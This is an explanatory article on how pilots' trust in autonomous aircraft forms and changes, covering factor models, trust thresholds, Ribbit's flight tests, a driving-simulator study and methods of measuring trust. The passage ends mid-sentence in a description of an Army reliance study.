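# How pilots' trust in autonomous aircraft forms, erodes and recovers

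## Trust, reliance and the factor models

Trust in automation is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In aviation, it concerns what pilots expect of equipment that handles part or all of a flight, and how much they let that equipment do. Engineers now build optionally piloted aircraft, which can fly with or without a pilot on board. They often test these aircraft with a safety pilot in the seat who leaves the flying to the aircraft but can take over at any moment.

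Near the end of such a test, the aircraft is a few hundred feet above the runway and descending under its own control. The safety pilot watches the centreline and the airspeed, with one hand close to the switch that disconnects the automation. Nothing has gone wrong. In the next half minute the pilot will either press the switch or leave it alone, and that choice will depend on more than the quality of the software. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied how trust forms, holds and fades in what they call human-autonomy teaming, where a person and a system that can act by itself work together and depend on each other.

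### What the terms mean

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to machines, provides a widely used definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help one achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A pilot on final approach faces uncertainty because the next gust is unpredictable, and is vulnerable because they are in the aircraft. An engineer who later replays a recording of the landing faces neither condition, and so has no need to trust the software.

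Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation act. Lee and See distinguished it from trust using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this scheme, so a pilot may trust an autopilot but not rely on it, for example because there is no time to set it up. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, operators who were sure of their own skill and doubted the system tended to choose manual control. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, conclude that trust and reliance generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely.

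Trustworthiness is how well the system performs in the conditions at hand, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and that performance. Pilots overtrust the system when they trust it more than its performance warrants and undertrust it when they trust it less than that, though Lee and See call undertrust "distrust".

Trust can fall while the software and the pilot's reliance on it stay the same. In the approach example, suppose the aircraft handles a light crosswind well, and the pilot believes it does and leaves the switch alone. The next morning, the pilot hears that another aircraft of the same type landed hard, but not that a worn tyre was to blame. The pilot is uneasy but still lets the aircraft land itself, because the test plan calls for an automatic landing unless the aircraft strays outside set limits. The pilot now undertrusts the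 aircraft, which is as capable as it was the day before.

Reliance can change while trust does not. Suppose a truck rolls onto the runway, the tower orders the aircraft to abandon its landing, and the pilot disconnects the automation and climbs away by hand because the procedure requires it. Anyone counting disengagements would count this one against the automation, even though the pilot trusts it as much as before. Trustworthiness can also change while trust and reliance stay the same. If dirt covers a sensor and no warning light comes on, a well-calibrated pilot becomes overtrusting without changing their opinion of the automation. Calibration is a relation between trust and trustworthiness, so it can change only if at least one of them does. It can stay good when both change, as when the wind rises past what the software handles well and the pilot, knowing this, trusts it less.

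These distinctions matter when working out why a machine goes unused. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, mention SWORD, a military robot that went to Iraq in 2007 in full working order. Soldiers never used it in the field because technical malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to act safely. The malfunctions were real, so the soldiers' trust may have been about right, even though leaving a working robot unused looks like undertrust.

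Trust can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in a particular case. Lee and See therefore add two measures: resolution, or how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, or how closely trust is tied to one function or moment. A pilot whose trust has low functional specificity has a single opinion of "the aircraft", while one whose trust has high specificity trusts it in cruise, less in the landing flare, and less still when the runway is wet.

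### Three kinds of flight automation

The equipment determines what a pilot has to trust. A conventional autopilot holds the altitude or follows the route that the crew sets and, on suitably equipped aircraft and runways, can land. The crew engages it, selects its mode and watches the result. Each mode has a narrow job, so pilots can judge the autopilot one mode at a time.

An emergency automatic function leaves the flying to the pilot until a crash is close. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which was introduced in the F-16 fighter fleet in 2014. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It acts only after a human pilot would have manoeuvred,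 because its designers ranked not interfering above preventing collisions. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots. Most pilots will rarely or never experience a real activation, so their trust has to rest largely on explanations, demonstrations and what colleagues tell them.

An aircraft that flies from gate to gate taxis, takes off, navigates and lands by itself, and it selects actions as well as executing them. Its supervising pilot is what Hobbs and Li call "on the loop", which means the pilot receives updates and can give guidance but does not approve each step. The pilot normally relies on the aircraft, and does so by doing nothing. This makes a hand near the switch hard to interpret, because the pilot may doubt the aircraft or may only be following the test procedure.

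### What the factor models contain

A factor model lists and groups the things that influence trust. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose, which later writers shorten to 3P. These categories work well enough when applied to landing.

Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, including how reliable and predictable it is. If the safety pilot has seen the aircraft touch down close to the centreline on twenty flights and sees it holding its airspeed today, its performance supports trust. A bounced landing last week would count against trust.

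Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. A pilot who knows that the software points the nose into a crosswind and straightens it just before touchdown can make sense of a sharp swing of the nose at thirty feet. Without that knowledge, the pilot has little time to work out whether the swing is a correction or a fault.

Purpose covers why the designers built the automation and whether the crew is using it as they intended. If they designed the landing function for dry, paved runways and the runway is wet grass, the pilot has a reason to be wary of relying on it, even after twenty good landings on asphalt.

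People also infer one kind of information from another. A pilot who sees a run of good landings may infer that the algorithms are sound, and a pilot who knows what the designers intended may infer what the algorithms probably do. Lee and See argue that trust based on several kinds of information tends to be sturdier, and that it suffers when they conflict. Suppose the engineers have told a pilot that the aircraft abandons any unstable approach, and the pilot then watches it continue one. Even if the touchdown is good, the pilot's understanding of the process is now in doubt, along with every expectation based on it.

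The three grounds do not develop in a fixed order. Muir and Moray, who studied operators of automated plant in the 1990s, found that operators who had first read a description of what the automation was for began with faith and judged its predictability later. Theories modelled on close relationships between people had expected trust to start from predictable behaviour and end in faith. A test pilot who knows the manual but has not yet seen the aircraft land is in much the same position as those operators. Lee and See took Muir and Moray's result to mean that performance, process and purpose are levels of description, and that people first base their trust on whichever they have information about.

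They thought trust was partly analysis of this information and partly a judgement by category (this is a certified system, certified systems work), but mainly a feeling. In their view, the feeling influences the analysis more than the analysis influences the feeling, so the pilot with the breakfast story can be uneasy without having miscalculated.

Hoff and Bashir reviewed the experiments that followed Lee and See's paper and grouped the influences on trust by where variation in trust comes from. Their three layers are dispositional, situational and learned trust, often abbreviated DSL. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues summarise dispositional trust as what a person brings to automation before meeting a particular system. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust on experience with the system itself. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues,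 2024) lists culture, age, gender and personality as influences on dispositional trust. It lists workload, risk, task difficulty and a person's passing states, such as mood and attention, as influences on situational trust.

The layers change at different speeds. A safety pilot's general attitude to automation will hardly shift during a test campaign. Trust learned from experience with the aircraft can change with every landing, and situational trust can change within one approach if the wind picks up or the radio gets busy. Two pilots with the same flight history may therefore trust the aircraft differently on a given day because one of them slept badly.

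Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021) developed *IMPACTS*, which also focuses on the machine, with military teams of people and autonomous systems in mind. They argue that a system must show seven characteristics to gain and keep its human partner's trust: intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. For the landing aircraft, these translate roughly into the following questions.

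- Intention: is the aircraft working towards the same goal as the pilot?
- Measurability: can the pilot check its behaviour against a standard?
- Performance: does it land well?
- Adaptivity: does it adjust when the wind shifts?
- Communication: do pilot and aircraft exchange what each needs, in time to use it?
- Transparency: can the pilot see why it is doing what it does?
- Security: could somebody tamper with it, for instance by faking its satellite signal?

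Some of this restates 3P. Security doesn't appear to, and a pilot flying near a source of signal jamming would want it on the list. The evidence for the list as a whole is modest. Hou and colleagues used it to design a decision aid for engaging targets, and experts who controlled several unmanned vehicles in a large exercise gave the aid good reviews. This supports using the list as a design checklist, but it doesn't show which of the seven elements led to the good reviews, or whether the experts would still have trusted the aid without one of them. Hou and Dunwoody also took part in the flight-test study with Wang, which applies a version of IMPACTS, so that study is not an independent check on the model.

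### Which factors matter most

None of these lists ranks its entries. Hancock and colleagues tried to rank the influences on trust in robots with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into average effects. They grouped the influences by whether they came from the human, the robot or the environment. They collected 29 empirical studies, and took 69 correlations from 10 of them and 47 experimental comparisons from 11. The correlation r measures how closely a factor and trust are related. For the experiments, Cohen's d measures the difference in average trust between two groups, in standard deviations. Under the convention they used, an r of .25 or a d of .50 is a medium effect, and an r of .40 or a d of .80 is a large one.

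Five years later, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) widened the search from robots to all automation. It drew 164 experimental comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. Its experimental measure, g, is interpreted the same way as d.

| Source of influence | Robots, r | Robots, d | Automation, r | Automation, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
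| All factors | .26 | .71 | .34 | .48 |
| The machine | .24 | .67 | .41 | .53 |
| The human | .09 | −.02 | .16 | .49 |
| The environment | .11 | .47 | too few studies | too few studies |

The machine ranks first in every column that separates the sources of trust. Hancock and colleagues split machine factors into performance, such as reliability and false-alarm rate, and attributes, such as a robot's personality or its likeness to a human. Performance had the strongest link with trust of anything they measured (r = .34, d = .71). The d rests on only two experiments, though these agree closely. The r leaves nearly nine-tenths of the variation in trust unexplained, so how well the aircraft flies only partly predicts a pilot's trust.

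Robot attributes had almost no correlation with trust (.03), yet across eight experiments their effect on it was d = .47. In Hoff and Bashir's model, as McGrath and colleagues describe it, features like appearance affect trust only by changing how well people think the system performs. The correlation fits that view better than the experiments do, but the question can't be settled from either set of averages, because they don't show whether people took a friendlier robot for a more competent one.

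The low figures for human factors deserve little weight. The −.02 figure summarises two studies with results as far apart as +.01 and −.88, and Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that people's characteristics do not matter. The 2016 analysis supported this warning, with an experimental effect of .49 for human factors, close to the effect for machine factors. McGrath and colleagues report that a 2021 meta-analysis of trust in AI, by Kaplan and others, also found strong human influences, including expertise and culture, and environmental influences such as risk and the length of the working relationship. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a follow-up to the 2011 analysis, kept the three categories and found additional significant factors.

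It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a cockpit. The studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled include some on a health assistant for older adults and a robotic interface for the home, where a failure would harm the user much less than a failed landing would. Performance probably matters at least as much to a safety pilot as to the owner of a household robot, but the effect sizes are not reliable estimates for pilots.

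### The snapshot objection

Nearly all the robot studies had measured trust once, by questionnaire, after the interaction. Hancock and colleagues acknowledged that the field had mostly looked at "the momentary state of trust" and not at how it develops. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this the "snapshot" view. They illustrate the problem by plotting two people whose trust is equal at one moment but follows different courses over time.

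Suppose two safety pilots each rate their trust in the aircraft at 60 out of 100 after a day's flying. One joined the programme at 35 and has risen with every landing. The other started at 85 and has been falling since the aircraft drifted off the centreline. A questionnaire given only at the end of the day would not distinguish them, and a list of factors that explains one score may explain the other equally well. Yet the first pilot may soon be ready to sit through an approach with both hands in their lap, while the second may take over at the next wobble. A chief test pilot would want to know about this difference when deciding who flies the next day.

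*The dynamic nature of trust* (2023), a position paper on human-robot interaction, also argues that one-shot experiments cannot show trust growing or declining, and calls for studies that follow people over time. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) criticizes research that limits trust to the factors behind reliance, and calls for models of how trust changes over many interactions. By the time *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) was published, there was a growing body of research on trust over time. Some studies examined how trust develops, breaks and recovers, and others tried to predict a person's trust in real time. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism in their work on optionally piloted aircraft, calling the traditional factor models static.

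The objection is hard to answer when applied to the experiments, but it goes too far when applied to the models. Lee and See's account centres on a feedback loop in which trust affects whether people use the automation, use determines what they see of it, and what they see changes their trust. For example, a pilot who never lets the aircraft land itself gets no chance to see how it lands. Lee and See also describe two imaginary operators whose initial trust differs only slightly. One has just enough trust to engage the automation, watches it work, and comes to trust it a good deal more. The other trusts it slightly less, takes manual control and gains no such experience, so that operator's trust may decline. The gap between them widens although both have the same machine. Guo and Yang gave very nearly the same account sixteen years later.

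The loop between trust and reliance should be weaker for a safety pilot than for a crew that is free to choose. Under a test plan, the pilot must sit through automatic landings whether or not they would have chosen them, so even a pilot who doubts the system gathers evidence about it. In Hoff and Bashir's model, too, learned trust changes during use, and situational trust can change from one minute to the next.

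Neither 3P nor the three layers specify how far trust should fall after one bad landing, or how many good ones would restore it. They also don't predict whether a bounce followed by ten smooth landings leaves the pilot with the same level of trust as ten smooth landings followed by a bounce. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues similarly object that most models of how trust changes are conceptual and have parts that are difficult to measure. Lee and See did report an equation, which Lee and Moray had fitted to operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant, but it came from the data of that experiment and not from the three Ps. It was an autoregressive model, which calculates present trust partly from trust at the previous step. Models of this kind, and the later Beta models, give the size and speed of each change, but not how much trust is enough at a given point in a flight. For that, Wang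 and colleagues used the IMPACTS homeostasis model and the idea of a trust threshold, the level of trust the pilot needs at that moment to leave the switch alone.

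## Trust and the level each flight phase demands

The trust threshold is how sure a pilot has to be of an autonomous aircraft to leave it in control, and it changes during a flight. A pilot has time to notice and correct an error at 3,000 feet but almost none at 50 feet, so the threshold is higher at 50 feet. A pilot may therefore let the aircraft fly itself at 3,000 feet and take over at 50 feet without changing their opinion of its software.

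Let T be the pilot's trust and θ the threshold at a given moment, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The pilot leaves the automation in control while T is above θ and takes over when T is below it. Suppose trust is 0.70 and the threshold is 0.40. If a gusty approach raises the threshold to 0.75, the pilot takes over. The pilot also takes over if the threshold stays at 0.40 but a bad swerve cuts trust to 0.35. Trust ends up 0.05 below the threshold in both cases, and a log of the switch would look the same.

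The idea is useful only if researchers can tell trust and threshold apart. Roughly, trust concerns the aircraft, and the threshold concerns the rest of the situation, such as how bad an accident would be and how much time there is to recover. One gust can easily affect both, because it can lead a pilot to think that gusts make any landing harder, which raises the threshold, and that this particular software handles them badly, which lowers trust.

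### The homeostasis model

In *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis*, Hou describes a five-step trust management system that would track an operator's trust in a machine and act when that trust strayed too far from what the machine deserved. Hou borrowed the word homeostasis for it from biology, where it refers to the way a body keeps conditions such as temperature within narrow limits.

1. Before the operation, the system computes a value for the operator's dispositional trust.
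2. During the operation, it adjusts this value for the circumstances and for any difference between what the operator expected the machine to do and what the machine did. The result is its estimate of the operator's trust.
3. It separately estimates how much trust the machine deserves. It starts from how trustworthy the operator perceives the machine to be, and corrects this using the machine's assessment of itself.
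4. A comparator sets one estimate against the other. If the result lies outside set bounds, on either side, the comparator sends a request for trust repair.
5. An adaptation engine combines data on the operator's state and the situation, infers why trust changed, and picks a response, such as an explanation or an offer of manual control.

The comparator checks calibration, while the pilot's decision to take over depends on the gap between trust and the threshold. The two are easy to confuse because Hou also calls the comparator's bounds "thresholds". The invented cases below illustrate the distinction, assuming that the comparator tolerates a difference of 0.10 in either direction.

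| Invented case | Trust | Deserved trust | Trust threshold | Pilot | Trust management system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi on a calm morning | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Leaves the automation on | Does nothing |
| Landing in gusts | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | Takes over | Does nothing |
| Cruise with a faulty sensor | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Leaves the automation on | Requests repair |

In the gusty landing, a pilot whose trust is well calibrated takes over, and there is no lost trust to repair. A designer who treated every takeover as lost trust would have the aircraft apologise even when the pilot took over because of the weather.

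The faulty sensor is a harder case than the table suggests. If the aircraft can't detect the fault, its self-assessment will be too high. The estimate of deserved trust also starts from the pilot's perception, which is too high as well. The system might then put deserved trust close to 0.80 and do nothing when the pilot most needs a warning. Hou's example of repair is easier because the robot, which arrives late after losing its satellite signal, can identify and explain the cause. That example concerns trust that has fallen too low, and Hou gives less detail on what the system should do when trust is too high.

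When Hou described the system in 2024, the prototype, simulator evaluations and field trials were still future work. Hou noted that the available trust measures would constrain the system because they have limited sensitivity and practicality in the field. The military exercise that gave some support to the IMPACTS factors did not test the comparator.

### Ribbit's flight tests

Wang and colleagues used the homeostasis model to plot trust and the threshold as two lines on one graph. Their material came from Ribbit, a Toronto company automating small aircraft to carry cargo to hard-to-reach places. Ribbit fitted its autonomy system to a Quad City Challenger 2, a two-seat ultralight, which could then fly from gate to gate by itself. Engineers could follow the flight from a ground station, which also had controls for a remote pilot. According to Canadian Aviator's *Transport Canada Inks Agreement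 for Autonomous Flight Testing* (2023), every hands-free flight up to July 2023 had a safety pilot on board.

From 2021 to 2023, Ribbit recorded about 200 hours with the aircraft in motion, in summer and winter and in crosswinds up to the maximum demonstrated for the type. The crews rehearsed each test in simulation first. They flew to set a benchmark for human performance, build a mathematical model of the aircraft, tune and check the system, and show it to outsiders, but nobody was studying trust at the time.

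After the flights, two test pilots and three test engineers who had all worked on them reviewed cockpit video, flight displays and graphs of how closely the aircraft had followed its commands. They then judged what their trust and their threshold had been, from 0 for no trust to 1 for absolute trust. They based these judgements on clues that included the timing of disengagements, precautionary body language and errors in following the flight path. Wang and colleagues plotted the resulting curves for sample sequences.

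The threshold line rises above the trust line when the pilot intervenes, as the model predicts. This is almost no evidence for the model, because the raters could see the interventions when they placed the lines and could hardly have placed them differently. The curves are more useful for showing what the crew thought had moved each line.

### Taxi and takeoff

Crew members worried little about taxiing. The aircraft moved slowly along fixed routes, responded slowly and needed only simple control. Crew members differed in their tolerance for risk, but they perceived the threshold as very low, and trust stayed fairly level.

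The test pilot still sometimes chose to taxi by hand. Ribbit had generally set the system to accelerate and brake more gently than a human pilot does, and the pilot grew impatient when the day's test had nothing to do with taxiing. The engineers thought the system was performing as it should. Wang and colleagues depict the impatience as raising the trust threshold until it exceeds the pilot's trust, at which point the pilot takes over.

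Leaving the trust line level seems right, because the pilot had no evident doubt that the aircraft would reach the runway. But including impatience in the threshold makes the concept too broad, since more trust in the brakes would not have made the aircraft taxi faster. If the threshold can include any reason a pilot has for taking over, it can't predict takeovers, because it can be adjusted afterwards to explain any of them. It would be clearer to treat impatience as a separate preference for manual control, much as Lee and See treated self-confidence as separate from trust.

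Takeoff fits the threshold idea better. As the aircraft gathered speed, the crew felt stronger acceleration and vibration and perceived more risk. They also had more to do, because they were watching the speed, centreline, engine, remaining runway and any objects on it while listening to the radio. Wind raised the threshold further. The cockpit camera recorded the test pilot's hand hovering over the disengage switch during the takeoff roll and initial climb.

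Reliance, as defined, had not changed, because the automation was still flying. But the pilot had cut the time a takeover would need. That probably makes it safer to leave the automation on, so a hovering hand may help a pilot cope with a high threshold without taking over. Jeremy Wang, a co-founder of Ribbit, told Canadian Aviator that on an early gate-to-gate flight the safety pilot "did nothing but sit in the cockpit", but a pilot who does nothing to the controls can still be very close to using them.

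Around lift-off, the software has to switch smoothly from the control rules for the runway to those for a full-power climb. Any sudden drop of the nose at that point raised the pilot's stress and lowered trust, even when the motion was safe. Once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure, the trust threshold fell and settled at a new level for flight.

### Cruise and landing

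The crew had their longest look at the system in steady conditions during cruise. The system held level flight and made turns, climbs and descents, and Wang and colleagues report that it always gave a smoother ride and followed the path more precisely than the test pilot did. The crew's trust grew slowly as they watched. Their experience with ordinary autopilots probably gave them some trust in the system before they first flew with it, but it may also have raised the threshold by leading them to expect more.

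Flights for system identification were the exception. System identification means building a mathematical model of how an aircraft moves. On these flights, the pilot or the software performs frequency sweeps, rocking the aircraft about one axis at a time at a range of speeds so that engineers can measure its response. The test pilots accepted larger and faster oscillations when they were flying than when the software was, even though they knew that the software had finer control and, with proper planning, would stay within the aircraft's limits.

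Wang and colleagues suggest that the rollercoaster-like motion and the loss of a sense of control lowered the pilots' trust, and note that textbooks on this kind of testing describe the same reluctance. If so, the pilots undertrusted the software, since they knew it was the better controller. More charitably, they may have trusted the software as much as ever and wanted a wider margin because a late takeover would be more dangerous. A pilot who is making the oscillations can feel the loads build and stop at once, while a supervising pilot has to notice a problem, decide that it is one and press the switch. We can't tell from the recordings which explanation is right.

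The crew's threshold rose faster during landing than in any other phase and reached its highest values, even though a steady approach removes much of the danger of a hard landing or of floating back up. The aircraft has to lose energy, which is generally harder than adding it with the engine, and follow a precise path to the ground while moving about more than in cruise. In the flare, when the nose comes up just before touchdown, the system cuts engine power and so loses one means of control. The pilot kept a hand near the switch, as at takeoff.

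After the aircraft left the runway, the threshold and trust both fell back towards their levels for taxiing. If trust had grown in cruise because the crew learned that the system flies well, that growth should have lasted after landing. Part of it may therefore have come from feeling comfortable in smooth flight, and would have to build again on the next trip.

### What a takeover shows

A takeover alone does not show that a pilot has lost trust, because the threshold can rise while trust stays the same. The Australian air force's JabX, a Jabiru J400 light aircraft converted to carry cargo autonomously, flew from Queensland to South Australia in May 2026. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Autonomous flight takes off* (2026), its safety pilot intervened once in 12 hours of flying, because of weather. The weather may have raised the pilot's threshold or made the pilot doubt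 that this system could cope, or a rule may have required the pilot to step in. Only doubt about the system would be a drop in trust, and only in that case would the engineers have reason to ask whether the pilot was right about the software.

A flight without takeovers is also hard to interpret. *Autonomous Cessna 150, Helicopter Team Up in Rescue Test* (Ryan, 2026) mentions a 3,199-mile flight in September 2026 by Joby Aviation's modified Cessna Caravan, during which the safety pilot made no control inputs. If that pilot was free to step in, trust stayed above the threshold throughout. But it could have been far above the threshold the whole time or barely above it on each landing, and there would have been no takeovers in either case. To tell how far above it was, researchers need to measure trust and perceived risk on the flight itself.

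### How much weight the flight tests can bear

The Ribbit study lacks such measures. The raters knew how each flight had ended, and a pilot who has just watched a safe landing on video may remember less doubt than they felt at the time. The raters were also judging their own behaviour and, in the engineers' case, the system they had tested. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit, which wants people to trust its aircraft. An outside rater could have provided a useful check by scoring the hand positions from the video without knowing what the crew remembered.

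Wang and colleagues show curves for sample sequences but give no averages, so it is unclear how typical the curves are or how much the five people differed. They also withheld some technical details as proprietary. The strongest evidence comes from the camera and instruments, which recorded where the pilot's hands were and when the pilot disengaged the system. These recordings support the claim that pilots guard the switch more closely near the runway, but the evidence on whether their trust stayed level as they did so comes from memory.

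The analysed flights were nominal, meaning that they went more or less as planned. The study mentions rejected takeoffs, abandoned landings and precautionary landings as possibilities but gives no trust curves for them. The largest loss of trust in the phase-by-phase account is a brief one after the nose drops or during a frequency sweep. These flights could not show how far trust would fall after a serious failure, or whether it would return to its old level.

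*Human-Computer Interaction and Human-AI Collaboration in Advanced Air Mobility* (2024), a review, describes work by Valente and others that used videos of flights to study passengers' trust in autonomous air taxis. Trust itself differed between takeoff, cruise and landing, and between clear, dark and foggy conditions. Wang and colleagues instead attribute most of the effect of flight phase to the threshold, the level of trust each phase demands. The findings may differ because passengers have no switch to press. People who rate only their trust may also include the risk of the moment in their answer, and so report something closer to the margin between their trust and the threshold.

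Wang and colleagues planned follow-up studies to measure trust, and recommended specific, repeatable manoeuvres under controlled conditions. None of these studies appears to have been published by December 2026. Ribbit has kept flying, and in May 2026, near Ottawa, its autonomous Cessna 150 searched for a simulated missing person and changed its flight plan using information from other aircraft. An autonomous Bell 412 helicopter carried out the simulated evacuation. One person commanded the mission, and Ryan reports that a safety pilot sat in each aircraft. A repeat of the trust study on flights like these would have to consider the threshold of the commander, who isn't on board, as well as the pilots' thresholds.

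### Thresholds in a driving simulator

The closest evidence to a controlled test of the threshold idea comes from cars. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, put 16 people in a driving simulator with a car that could steer and control its own speed. Once the automation was available, the drivers could switch it on or off. The route passed through construction zones, where the car had to merge left past people at work. The drivers did not know that the automation would make no mistakes. At red lights and stop signs, the simulation paused and the drivers separately rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload.

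Jeevanandam and Jain assumed that a driver leaves the automation on when at least one of three conditions holds:

T > θ_T, or R < θ_R, or W > θ_W

Here T is trust, R is perceived risk and W is workload, and each θ is a cut-off that stays fixed for that driver. The driver takes over only when all three conditions fail. Leaving workload aside, the driver keeps the automation on at any level of trust while perceived risk is below θ_R. Once perceived risk reaches θ_R, the driver needs trust above θ_T to keep it on.

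The model was fitted to each driver separately. In six of the fitted models, switching depended on trust alone, in three on perceived risk alone, and in three on trust combined with risk or workload. In the other four, no rating crossed its cut-off. The three drivers whose switching depended on risk alone are the closest equivalent to a pilot who takes over because the trust threshold rose.

The evidence for those three is thin. One of the models matched the driver's on-off choices only 59% of the time, while the other two matched more than 80% of choices in the data used to fit them. Jeevanandam and Jain then refitted the better models to the first half of each drive and predicted the second half, and those two scores fell to 67% and 36%. The same test gave scores between 82% and 100% for the three drivers whose switching had followed trust alone. Even a high score can be weak evidence,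 because one model matched 90% of a driver's choices over the full drive without predicting a single switch.

The construction zones also tended to lower trust as well as raise perceived risk in the models that fitted the ratings well, even though the car drove through them perfectly. A difficult landing could easily have both effects on a pilot, which is a reason to doubt curves that show trust staying level while only the threshold rises.

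The two studies differ on workload. In the account by Wang and colleagues, a heavier workload at takeoff raises the threshold and brings the pilot closer to taking over. Jeevanandam and Jain assumed that a busy driver is more likely to leave the automation on. But they gave their drivers no second task, and workload affected the switching in only one fitted model, so their data don't show which view is right. The effect may depend on where the work comes from. Flying by hand may seem simpler to a pilot who is busy watching the automation, but taking over would add to the load of a pilot who is busy with the radio. During takeoff, a safety pilot has to watch the automation and handle the radio.

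## How trust is measured in the cockpit

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot measure it directly. They infer it from evidence such as answers on a form, switch presses or changes in heart rate, all of which can vary for reasons unrelated to trust. The Ribbit crew reconstructed their trust from video after the flights, but other teams have collected evidence of trust while people were flying or commanding aircraft.

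### Questionnaires after the flight

Researchers usually give the pilot a questionnaire after landing and add up the answers. The Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, has 12 statements about trust and distrust, and the pilot rates each on a seven-point scale. Other questionnaires, given before the flight, cover automation in general and so measure dispositional trust.

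A questionnaire completed after landing gives one score for the whole flight, so the snapshot objection applies. Hindsight can also affect the answers, as it may have done for the Ribbit raters.

Adding questions to a trust questionnaire can add little detail. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) used a 12-item questionnaire that asked about qualities such as dependability, responsiveness and consistency. Answers to the positively worded items were so closely related that they merged them into a single score, which kept 72% of the variation. Participants may have treated these items as much the same question.

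The wording of a rating question also affects what it measures. *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which a human pilot flew dogfights by following an AI agent's directions. Six students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School rated how appropriate the agent's behaviour was, and their ratings varied with the difficulty of the opponent. Appropriateness ratings are closer to perceived trustworthiness than to trust, because a pilot can think a hard turn appropriate and still be reluctant to let software fly it.

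### Ratings during the mission

The Continuous Online Numerical Score replaces the form with a single number from 1 (no trust) to 5 (total trust), which the operator can change at any time. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, tried it with 28 people who commanded four or eight simulated drones in a search for tornado survivors. Only five had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after each entry, and a researcher spoke up if the participant ignored it for a minute.

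The system suggested routes for the drones, and its suggestions were good in some three-minute blocks and poor in others. Participants could read a set of suggestions before deciding, or accept or reject it unread. Hartzler and colleagues treated unread acceptance as a sign of high trust, reading as moderately low trust, and unread rejection as very low trust. Unread acceptance was more common at higher ratings, but the overall link between ratings and behaviour was modest (Cohen's ω = .26, where .30 is a medium effect). Participants read 81% of the 841 sets and accepted only 23 unread, so there was little unread acceptance to compare with the ratings. Hartzler and colleagues suspected that participants read so many simply because they had time.

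Scielzo and Lin then used the scale in an F-16 simulator, with 14 military pilots and 14 people who had little or no flying experience. Each participant flew the fighter and used a tablet to command four simulated uncrewed jets on missions against enemy air defences. The jets combined their sensor readings into a confidence score for each of five possible targets, and the participant decided which were real and which were decoys. After each decision, a report showed whether it was right. The rating scale was on the same tablet and blinked after 45 seconds.

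Trust averaged 3.82 on missions where the confidence scores were accurate throughout or at the start, and 2.37 where they were inaccurate throughout or at the start. The ratings also agreed fairly well with the questionnaire after each mission (r = .59). The scale therefore seems to respond to the system's performance and to measure something close to what the questionnaire measures. But Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to ratings that participants entered soon after a report, when the system's latest success or failure was fresh in their minds, and this may have widened the gap between the two averages. They also pooled the pilots with the novices, so the averages don't show how well the scale works for pilots alone.

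Participants with higher questionnaire scores performed significantly better, both in telling targets from decoys (r = .41) and in following the system's recommendations (r = .48), but those who gave higher ratings did not. Participants answered the questionnaire after learning how the whole mission went, which may explain the difference.

Asking for a rating every 30 or 45 seconds gives much more detail than asking once per flight, but it is still too infrequent to track trust during the flare before touchdown, which lasts a few seconds. Answering also adds to the pilot's workload. In the drone study, participants often ignored the prompts until a researcher reminded them. A missing rating may mean that trust has not changed or that the person is too busy to answer, so this method is likely to work worst in the phases of flight where trust matters most.

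### What pilots do with the automation

Researchers can record pilots' behaviour without interrupting them. A computer logs, to a fraction of a second, when a pilot disengages the automation, overrides it or follows its advice. Researchers then count these events or calculate a proportion, such as the share of recommendations the pilot accepts. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) looked at a measure used for self-driving cars, the distance travelled per disengagement, according to *Automating Flight Control*, an article on its air combat trials.

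Counts of rare events reveal little about trust. Edwards Air Force Base reports that test pilots never had to press the safety switch while AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights there. That zero is as hard to interpret as Joby's long flight without takeovers.

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested directly whether pilots' stated trust in automation predicts their use of it (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*). Seventeen Army aviators, with an average of about 2,190 flight hours, used a desktop computer with a joystick and a mouse to do four jobs at once: watching a system display, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing resources. Automation could take over any of the jobs. It was 70% reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90% reliable in the other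 two.

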